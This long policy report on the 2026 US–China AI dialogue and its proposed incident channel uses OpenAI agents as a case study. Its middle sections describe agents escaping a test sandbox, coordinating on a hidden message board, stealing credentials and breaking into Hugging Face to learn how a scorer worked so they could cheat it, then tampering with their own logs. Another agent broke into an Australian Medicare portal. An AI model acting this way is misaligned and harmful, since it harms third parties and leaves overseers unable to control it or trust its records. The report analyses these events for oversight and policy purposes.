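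Reporters disagreed about what kind of meeting it would be. The Korea Times, using a report from South Korea's Yonhap agency, said the phrase appeared to refer to the two presidents' expected meeting in Shenzhen, where China would host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described a separate dialogue specifically on AI. Specialists could spend a day on the subject, which the presidents might discuss for only ten minutes alongside trade and Taiwan. The Chinese list slightly favours the second interpretation, because it covers the presidents' plans to attend APEC under a different item. But neither text names a place, a delegation leader or an agency, so either government could count a conversation in Shenzhen as the next exchange.

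#### What the texts leave undefined

Neither text defines an "incident", as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) both pointed out. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. The texts also do not identify the officials who would use the channel or set a time limit for using it.

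The text is looser in two ways than the proposal Bessent had described on Sunday. He had limited the channel to incidents that could affect national security, and the text has no such limit. Officials could therefore call about a smaller accident before it grows, but they could also be unsure when to call. The text also drops the word "notification", which implied that each government was expected to tell the other when something happens. It gives them a communication channel for doing so, but a government that keeps quiet would not break any promise in the text. The change may have been a Chinese condition or just shorter drafting.

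The trade results were far more specific than the AI commitments. The two governments agreed to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the White House said China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Outsiders can later check whether the coal arrived, but the only detail they can check in the AI commitments is the date of the next exchange. The Chinese list of results places the AI commitments seventh of eight, after cooperation against illegal drugs and before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

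At the end of the same list, the Chinese government announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list does not connect that memorandum with the AI channel, though a malfunction in a military AI system could plausibly fall under either.

### The name "super intelligence"

Trump had recently begun using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces the change to one of his social media posts. According to The Korea Times, he said that "artificial" made the intelligence sound "fake", that "super intelligence" was "much more accurate", and that all US government documents would use the new term. He also used it in his September address to the United Nations.

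Researchers used "superintelligence", usually as one word, long before Trump did, although *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* credits him with coining the phrase. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in almost every field. Such a machine is still hypothetical, and many people who work on AI safety consider building one the most dangerous thing the industry could do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Its many signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

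The administration uses the term much more broadly than that older meaning. For example, when the Commerce Department later announced its rule on remote access to AI chips, it put "American Super Intelligence Technology" in the title. A reader who knows only the older meaning could wrongly conclude from the White House's text that Washington and Beijing had opened negotiations on whether to build superhuman machines, or had declared that such machines already exist. The reader might also think that the incident channel was only for such machines and would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

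It is also doubtful that China adopted the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and many news organisations repeated this, including CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the Chinese list, published less than a day later, used "AI" throughout, as did the foreign ministry when it described the dialogue on 28 September. Xi may have told Trump that he did not mind what Americans called it. Trump's objection also has less force in Chinese, where the usual term, *rengong zhineng*, means roughly "man-made intelligence" and does not suggest something fake.

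The two texts otherwise match, so they clearly describe the same dialogue and channel. The two names could cause trouble if the governments try to write detailed rules, because they would first have to agree that an SI incident and an AI incident are the same thing.

### How far the July report came true

In July, Reuters correctly forecast the month of the talks and who would lead the American side. In September, it wrongly predicted that the talks would be devoted only to AI.

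Both governments' texts suggest that the New York meeting, though it lasted only a few hours and also covered other business, was the "first U.S.-China dialogue on AI" under Trump. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had used that description for the planned meeting. Each government's text refers to the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one, most likely New York. That earlier exchange could also be the presidents' conversation on 24 September, but Xi was already talking about continuing the dialogue that morning.

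Xinhua described the New York meeting in two ways in its own words. Its flash, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), said the "next round" would be in November, implying that New York had been a round of AI talks. Less than an hour and a half later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) described New York as the latest consultation between the two countries' economic and trade teams. Both descriptions are accurate because the meeting covered both subjects, but they let each government decide afterwards how far to treat it as an AI dialogue.

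Forecasts about the content were less accurate. Asia Times had expected intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier models to be near the top of the summit agenda. The AI sentences in both texts mention risks in general terms but do not mention intellectual property, even though Washington had spent much of the summer accusing Chinese companies of distillation. The agreed definitions Triolo had hoped for in July did not appear either.

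### First assessments

Most news organisations judged that the summit had achieved little of substance. Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026) wrote in the Reuters article *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives* that it had showcased personal diplomacy instead of big breakthroughs in economic relations. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* found more pomp than substance. These judgements covered the whole visit, and people expecting progress on tariffs, Taiwan or the war in Iran had more reason to be disappointed than those following only AI.

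Analysts who spoke to the Associated Press were more positive. They agreed that there had been no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the attention to lower-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". His point applies to AI, where the Geneva channel had little to sustain it once the officials who ran it left. A dialogue that depends on the friendship between Trump and Xi would be just as fragile.

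Berkowitz noted that some people had likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compared it in its headline to a nuclear hotline. The comparison fairly describes the goal, but it was premature given what the governments had agreed. When the United States and the Soviet Union established their hotline in 1963, they signed a memorandum with an annex that specified the cable route and the teleprinters at each end, whereas in September 2026 Washington and Beijing had one sentence each about the channel.

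Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more concerned that people would read too much into the dialogue. Stan quotes his statement on X that the United States was committed to diplomacy on superintelligence, but that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". Days after the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry described the same dialogue as compatible with a leading role for the UN. The two governments can exchange views on risks without resolving that disagreement, but it would be harder to avoid if they wanted to turn their findings into standards for other countries.

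The result seems a useful first step compared with what came before. The White House's fact sheet on the May summit had left AI out, and the two governments never announced a date for a second round after Geneva. This time both governments named the same month in writing, which made it much easier to tell whether they had kept their word. The purpose of the dialogue was less of an advance, because the two delegations had already exchanged views on risks in Geneva. The only new kind of cooperation was the incident channel, which nobody had built yet.

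## How an AI incident channel would work

Neither government has published a design for the incident channel. Each summit text gives it one sentence, and most of the other official evidence comes from Bessent. Stanciuc reported that Bessent, speaking in New York, presented his notification proposal as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

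Those remarks do not specify who would send an alert, what would trigger it or what it would contain. Analysts have proposed answers to some of these questions, mostly for reporting inside the United States, and older warning systems suggest other answers. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test case for these ideas because OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

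Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. In July OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. The set had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

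The agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them. In May, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving notes for one another there, and had used a flaw in Artifactory's software to get online. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, which wiped the notes, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again. Two days later, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. From 11 to 13 July, agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories.

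OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They counted 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating.

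Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own. The number of agents became public on 26 August, when OpenAI and the investigators published their reports.

### What counts as an incident

Bessent's test in September was whether an incident could affect national security, and an official in Washington could have argued either way about the Hugging Face breach. The victim was a private American company, and it found no tampering with public models or datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the agents also collected dozens of keys to other companies' services, and such keys can give access to systems in any country.

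Defining an incident by what the AI did, instead of how much damage it caused, would make clear which incidents to report. The Center for American Progress's narrow definition covers agents that break into outside computers without being told to. Under that definition, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the breach even though there were no known Chinese victims. But the two governments would also have to report trivial break-ins, such as an agent guessing the password to an abandoned website.

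Neither definition would cover what happened inside OpenAI in the weeks before the attack, when agents took control of one of the company's own systems. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because these reveal dangers before anyone is hurt. A company would be much more reluctant to have its near misses reported to a foreign government, so a channel that included them would probably receive few such reports.

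### Who detects it

A government can report only the incidents its companies notice, and OpenAI had several chances to notice this one. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked Artifactory offline, OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. The company fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. In its technical report, OpenAI admits that the leaders handling that incident did not see the significance of the message board.

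Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using an AI system that sorts through security signals. OpenAI's own tools raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and it concerned agents roaming OpenAI's network, not Hugging Face's. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after the FBI had received a report of it.

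Better monitoring would have changed this, but a channel between governments would not have. OpenAI says the system it has since installed, which checks the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### Who must tell the government

Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the break-in by 16 July. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. That account does not make clear whether he heard before the public did.

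No federal law required OpenAI to report the incident. The breach probably also fell below the reporting thresholds in the state laws of California, Illinois and New York, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. Even for an incident above those thresholds, the state laws would require little more than a summary. The memo recommends standard protocols that specify what a company must report about models it uses internally, to whom and by when. It also recommends that the government build up its capacity to receive such reports securely and verify them.

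China has a similar gap. Since November 2025, its rules have required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours. A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to report the incident. But China's main rules on generative AI do not cover agents that a laboratory is still testing, so a Chinese developer in OpenAI's position might not have to report it unless its own network had also suffered serious harm.

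#### The Medicare breach

Another OpenAI incident shows how much time can pass before any government learns of an incident from the company involved. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It happened about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

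OpenAI discovered the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. OpenAI waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach on 19 September, a day before Bessent proposed his notification mechanism in New York. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

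News of the breach therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI didn't write to anyone in the Australian government for the first 83 of those days, though it had known about the breach for at least four weeks by then. An official line between capitals could have saved the last nine days, but avoiding the four-week delay would have required a duty on OpenAI to report promptly. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response, and offered to help develop ways for AI companies and governments to disclose such incidents. Since the company took a month to write to the government of a close American ally, it would probably not have told Beijing any sooner.

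Those who receive alerts can also learn from the nine days. Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre, but OpenAI's message went to a different inbox.

### Who sends the alert, and how fast

The Asia Society's analysts warn that in both countries the necessary skill and authority are scattered across several agencies. Alerts will be slow if every agency has to approve them. A duty officer could instead send a short first message without a minister's approval, and specialists could follow with details. The officer would need written rules about when to send that first message.

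Even a quick official would be slow compared with the agents, and no message between governments could have stopped their attack on Hugging Face. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to the site. Working credentials for the company's internal systems appeared on the agents' message board 29 minutes later, and by the afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers.

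What Washington could have told Beijing depended on who in the United States knew what:

| Date | What people in the United States knew | What an alert could have added for Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI knew of serious tampering with one of its internal systems, and had earlier linked suspicious activity there to agents in a test | Early warning of a control problem at a leading laboratory, before any attack on Hugging Face |
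| 16 July | Hugging Face and law enforcement knew that AI agents had attacked the company, but not whose | Almost nothing, because Hugging Face published an account that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI had evidence that its own agents were probably responsible | The source of the attack, an explanation and traces to look for, one day before the public heard |

A well-run channel would therefore have given Beijing one extra day's notice in July, a week after the attack had finished. Beijing would have had much more notice if OpenAI had understood what it saw on 5 July and been obliged to report it. Even one day could matter a great deal if the victim were a Chinese ministry and Beijing suspected an American attack.

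### What the alert contains

The first line of an alert should make clear that an AI agent has already broken into a system. OpenAI's email to Services Australia is an example of what to avoid. It accurately described what the model had done and offered a briefing, but it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" and arrived among ordinary tip-offs from the public.

A first alert also needs the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the agents are still active, whether the sender believes it was an accident, and the name of a technical contact. Covino and his colleagues recommend a common standard for security alerts about agents, so that every recipient can read them quickly. They were writing for American companies and agencies, but a shared format would be even more useful between two governments that work in different languages.

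The most valuable details are traces that the recipient can search for in its own records. In July the agents stored stolen credentials and other files in an account on an outside service. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in, and that it had found both the storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The two companies worked out from that exchange that they were looking at the same incident. An alert to Beijing could have included the same account name and server address, and Chinese companies could have checked for them within hours.

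The alert should leave out instructions for repeating the attack. The agents had found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that companies in many countries use. OpenAI reported the first flaw to the developer, JFrog, on 6 July. JFrog could then repair the program for all its customers, including any in China, without either government handling the details.

### How the receiver checks it

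Beijing could confirm part of an alert by searching Chinese networks for the traces listed in it. A match would show that the agents had been on those networks, but not why. Finding no match would not prove that the alert was false.

Evidence about the agents' intentions is mostly in the developer's records. METR and Redwood learned that the agents were trying to fool a scorer because they received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and their findings came out more than five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement. The agents had also tampered with the logs of their own actions, so even an honest company can send a misleading account if it relies on such logs.

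OpenAI would be very unlikely to give such transcripts to the Chinese government, because they reveal an unreleased model's reasoning and hacking methods. A trusted investigator could perhaps read them and vouch for the conclusions, but Beijing might not trust an American one. For at least the first few days, the receiver would have to rely on traces, the sender's answers to its questions, and whether the sender's account made sense.

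### What the receiver does with it

A government that receives an alert can ask companies to cancel stolen credentials, block the addresses the agents use and look for damage. It can also refrain from retaliating. In July, the practical advice was already public because Hugging Face had told its users on the 16th to replace their access tokens. A channel could mainly have added the explanation that the attack was an accident at OpenAI.

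The September texts do not prevent the receiver from using the information for its own purposes. Its hackers could study how the agents got in and try the same method on companies that had not yet repaired their systems. Its officials could also publish an embarrassing alert to win an argument about whose AI is more dangerous. Promises to use alerts only for defence would help a little, but neither government could check whether the other kept them. The sender would be better protected by writing each alert on the assumption that the receiver's intelligence services will read all of it. The threat of losing future warnings would also deter misuse somewhat, if those warnings were useful to the receiver.

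### Earlier warning systems

Governments have been building channels like this since the 1960s, and the obligations they accepted varied widely:

| Arrangement | When a government must send a message | What the message must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Never, though either leader may use it in an emergency | Not specified |
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Immediately after an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war | Not specified |
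| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | At once, if an accident could spread radioactive material to another country in amounts that matter for safety | The nature, time and exact place of the accident, followed by its cause, likely course and other details |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | No binding duty to call or to answer in a crisis | Not specified |

Washington and Moscow set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. Each side promised to keep the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested it every hour. During the Arab–Israeli war in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States launched aircraft to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline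 to tell Moscow what the aircraft were for, so that Soviet commanders would not think the Americans were joining the war. An alert about an escaped AI agent would serve much the same purpose.

The 1971 agreement went further and required reporting, but each government had to judge for itself when an incident was dangerous enough to report. In November 1979 a training program at the American air-defence headquarters caused a false alarm of a Soviet missile attack. Days later, after the story had reached the press, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained in a message to President Jimmy Carter. The Soviet government did better in October 1986, when fire broke out on one of its submarines carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev told President Ronald Reagan privately before the news became public. The agreement also allowed either side to ask the other about an unexplained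 nuclear incident, and a similar provision would work well for AI incidents.

Gorbachev may have been quick to report the fire because of Chernobyl. After the reactor there exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing to other countries for more than two days, until Swedish monitoring stations detected the radiation. The convention on early notification followed within six months, and both the United States and China have joined it. The convention is the most detailed of the four models, with named contacts who must be reachable at all times. But it has not always worked. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied there had been an accident. The levels over Europe were too low to threaten anyone's health, so it was debatable whether the duty to notify applied.

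A duty to report AI incidents would be easier to evade than a duty to report radiation releases. Detectors in neighbouring countries pick up radiation, but nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach for almost three months.

The military lines between the United States and China have the most discouraging record. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. On 4 February 2023, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. The equipment was working, but China refused, and its defence ministry later said the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China, and a Chinese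 officer cannot easily discuss an incident before the party's leaders have decided what to say about it.

An AI channel could partly avoid this problem by using written messages, which a government can receive and act on without agreeing to a conversation. Beijing would also have more reason to accept a warning about an American accident than it had to take a call from a general whose forces had just shot down its balloon. It would probably still not answer calls about a suspected Chinese attack.

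### Objections

#### No duty to report

Either government could stay silent when it suited them. The usual reply is that the news tends to come out anyway, and a government looks better if it explains first than if it is caught hiding something. The news did come out in the Hugging Face case, where the company announced the break-in within days. The argument is less convincing for incidents like the Medicare breach, where the victim had noticed nothing and only the developer could tell what had happened.

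This is the most serious objection, and the two governments can do more about it separately than together. If Washington required American laboratories to report escaped agents within a day or two, its officials would at least have information to send through the channel. Beijing could do the same for Chinese laboratories, and neither government would need the other's agreement.

#### False alarms

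Agents in tests often do things their developers did not intend, most of them harmless. If a channel reported every such event, its recipients would soon learn to ignore it. This happens easily, as OpenAI's on-call team showed when it let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June.

It would help to rate incidents by severity, as nuclear regulators do on a scale from 0 to 7 so that officials abroad can quickly tell a minor fault from a disaster. The two governments could then send urgent alerts only about agents that are still active outside their developer's control, and leave other incidents for a monthly report. The sender should also be able to correct or withdraw an alert without embarrassment. Accusations should need much stronger evidence than warnings about one's own agents, because a mistaken accusation could do far more harm.

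#### Disclosure of weaknesses

A rival that receives an alert learns that a laboratory lost control of its agents, and may get clues about how. Leaving out the method reduces the danger but makes the alert less useful, because the receiver cannot be sure that its own systems are safe from the same attack. Reporting a software flaw to the developer solves much of this problem when the developer, like JFrog, can issue a fix. It works less well for power stations and hospitals, which may take months to install the fix.

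The sender would also reveal something about how well it can detect such incidents. That matters less for accidents than for espionage, since OpenAI and Hugging Face published long accounts of the July breach within weeks.

#### Hard attribution

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on an open-weight one. Covino and his colleagues expect attacks to become harder to attribute as capable open-weight models spread. Two governments that cannot tell who launched an attack might use the channel to blame each other.

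Attribution is one reason to have the channel. A developer that reports its own runaway agents already knows where they came from, so the victim's government does not have to guess. But a government could also lie and describe a deliberate hacking operation as an accident. If an American agent that had reportedly escaped copied naval plans, Beijing would be right to be suspicious. The agents' behaviour would offer some evidence. In July, for example, they were after the scoring method for a test, which no spy agency would want. If a criminal group ran its own copy of an open-weight model, the channel would only let the two governments compare what they had seen.

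#### Shared monitoring and crisis management

Supporters of a channel see it as a way to manage crises and do not claim that it would prevent attacks. Scott Singer told Chen before the New York talks that both governments wanted to be sure they could manage a cross-border crisis effectively. The evidence from July supports a channel for that limited purpose. Although it could not have kept up with the agents, officials could have used it to explain the agents' actions before a foreign government drew the wrong conclusion.

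Samm Sacks's idea of joint monitoring goes further. She thinks both countries, whatever their rivalry, are vulnerable to the massive damage that unmonitored frontier agents can now cause. Monitoring inside each other's laboratories is out of the question for now, but some of the agents' activity in 2026 was public, including the thousands of messages on the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring. A researcher in Beijing could have found those as easily as one in San Francisco. If a channel had let governments ask about incidents as well as report their own, the Chinese government could have asked whose agents they were weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and American officials would have had a reason to call OpenAI.

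## What became of the commitments by early December

In September, the two governments promised another exchange on AI by or in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government is known to have announced a separate meeting of officials or specialists that month, or to have named anyone who would answer an alert. Bessent also said that autumn that both presidents want humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this.

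### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the presidents met, Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

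This was more practical than the September texts, in which the two sides promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits. Researchers had been recommending an exchange of testing methods since before the Geneva talks. But Bessent was describing what he expected to happen, and China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention testing.

An exchange on testing would be hard to make useful because the American criteria for hacking ability are classified, and China's compulsory tests mostly assess the text a model produces.

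Containing models during tests would be an easier subject to discuss. The breach of Hugging Face began in a test of hacking skills, so laboratories in both countries have reason to learn how to run such tests safely. An American specialist could explain how to cut a test computer off from the internet without revealing how well any model can hack.

Bessent warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests would not always coincide. Trump had complicated matters further at the September summit by saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent could still promise an exchange of best practices, perhaps because such an exchange does not bind anyone.

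### What the presidents said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on the sidelines of the APEC summit, their third meeting that year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they held hands and hugged briefly, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

#### Guardrails

Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In an interview with NBC he spoke of minimum guardrails instead, and said that he and Xi had not discussed what the minimum would be. By Trump's account, the two men had agreed only that some guardrails would be good, though the headline of BigGo Finance's report on the interview, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), makes this sound like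 a settled agreement.

He had been equally vague about guardrails in May. Six months and two summits later, he had still not publicly named one that both countries would adopt. But he had gone from being reluctant to add guardrails in September to saying that the two countries needed some.

#### The Chinese account

China published its own account the same day. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The wording presents this as Xi's recommendation rather than an agreement between the two presidents. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific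 safety mechanism.

Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump called for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". In Xinhua's Chinese account of the September talks, Trump used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence when he said that AI concerns the future of humanity. By November, Xinhua was translating his preferred term literally, as *chaoji zhineng*, while Xi still used the ordinary one. Chinese officials were apparently willing to report the American term as Trump's but not to use it themselves.

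Xi's message had also narrowed. In September he proposed continuing the dialogue, discussed AI's benefits as well as its risks, and complained about the two countries guarding against each other. The November accounts contain only one sentence from him on AI, which is entirely about safety. They do not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, and they contain no complaint about chips, although the Commerce Department had announced its rule on remote access only three days earlier.

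That silence could mean Beijing wanted to keep the dispute over chips from harming cooperation on safety. It is weak evidence, though, because these accounts are selective and Xi may have complained in private. He also asked both sides to address each other's concerns about trade, which could easily include export controls.

#### Trump's rejection of global rules

At the APEC leaders' meeting that day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. According to EconoTimes, he also acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

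Trump's opposition to global rules was consistent with what he had said about joint guardrails. An understanding with China alone leaves Washington free to decide what it will do and when to stop, whereas a global system of rules could give dozens of other governments a say over American companies. Kratsios had drawn the same distinction after the September summit. China prefers the UN but is willing to talk to Washington, so a bilateral dialogue is the one arrangement that both governments accept.

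### Whether the promised exchange took place

Whether the two governments kept their promise depends on what they meant by an exchange, which the September texts left open. If a conversation between the presidents counts, they kept it on 19 November, at least on a loose reading of the American deadline. Bessent's speech supports this interpretation, since he presented the Shenzhen meeting as the occasion to advance the dialogue.

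The promise may instead have meant a separate meeting on AI, as ABC News described it in September. There is no public evidence that such a meeting took place. Officials could have met without announcing it, and Washington had been slow to confirm the New York talks.

The Chinese-language account lists He Lifeng among the participants in Shenzhen, along with three other Politburo members, Cai Qi, Wang Yi and Huang Kunming. Bessent had also travelled to Shenzhen, so the two leaders of the New York talks could have discussed AI separately. But none of the four Chinese officials is an AI specialist, and the published accounts do not mention anyone who tests models, although the list of participants ends with "and others".

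The presidents also had many other subjects to cover, including Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal immigrants and online fraud, so they cannot have discussed the technical questions that Bessent raised on 10 November in much depth.

Progress was slow on trade as well as AI. The Board of Trade, which came out of the same series of summits, held its first meeting on 13 November, according to BigGo Finance, and the two governments were identifying goods for the tariff cuts announced in September. They had not finalised the cuts by the time the presidents met, but outsiders could at least tell that the board had met and what it was working on.

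The two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi said the key to keeping up the momentum was to act on what the leaders had already agreed. The plan could give the AI dialogue a timetable and a list of officials, but the Chinese accounts do not say whether it will cover AI.

### Human involvement in military decisions

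On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He ranked this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, AsiaOne reported. As a broad principle for all military uses of AI, it would go well beyond what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in 2024:

| Statement | What it covers | What it requires | Who put it in writing |
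|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Both governments, in separate documents |
| Xi, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | All AI | Human control at all times | China only, as Xi's recommendation |
| Trump and Xi, according to Bessent on 20 November 2026 | Military decisions made with AI, or perhaps only major operations | Human involvement | Neither government |

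#### How much it would cover

Bessent described the scope differently within the same interview. He referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

The word "major" makes a large difference. Some warships carry automatic guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor approving each shot, because there may be only seconds to react. If AI controlled these guns, a rule covering any military decision would forbid using them that way, but one limited to major operations would not. Neither navy is likely to give up such a defence, so the narrower rule is probably closer to what the presidents meant.

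Involvement is also a weaker requirement than control. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day from an AI-generated list is involved in every strike, but may have no time to check whether the system is right. The Lima statement was narrower but clearer, because human control over a nuclear launch suggests that a person makes the decision and can refuse.

The United States might not have to change much to keep the new commitment. A Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, already required weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Washington could argue that following the directive was enough.

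A broad commitment would still be worth having if both militaries took it seriously. In a crisis, one side's automated system could react to the other's, and the fighting could escalate before any commander understood what started it. Requiring a person to approve each major step would slow the escalation. But neither country could easily check that the other was complying, since a missile launched by a machine looks the same on radar as one launched by an officer.

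#### Whether Xi agreed to it

Bessent is a senior source who had just returned from the summit, and his account is compatible with Xi's published remark about human control. He may have been describing an exchange that the Chinese officials summarised more generally. Beijing had some reason to prefer the general version, because a statement about AI as a whole does not single out the Chinese military.

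However, the Chinese accounts do not mention military AI, in English or in Chinese. This omission matters more than it would for a trade deal, because such a commitment is meant to tell officers on both sides what their leaders will allow. Those officers cannot follow a rule they know only from a Treasury secretary's television interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work in practice.

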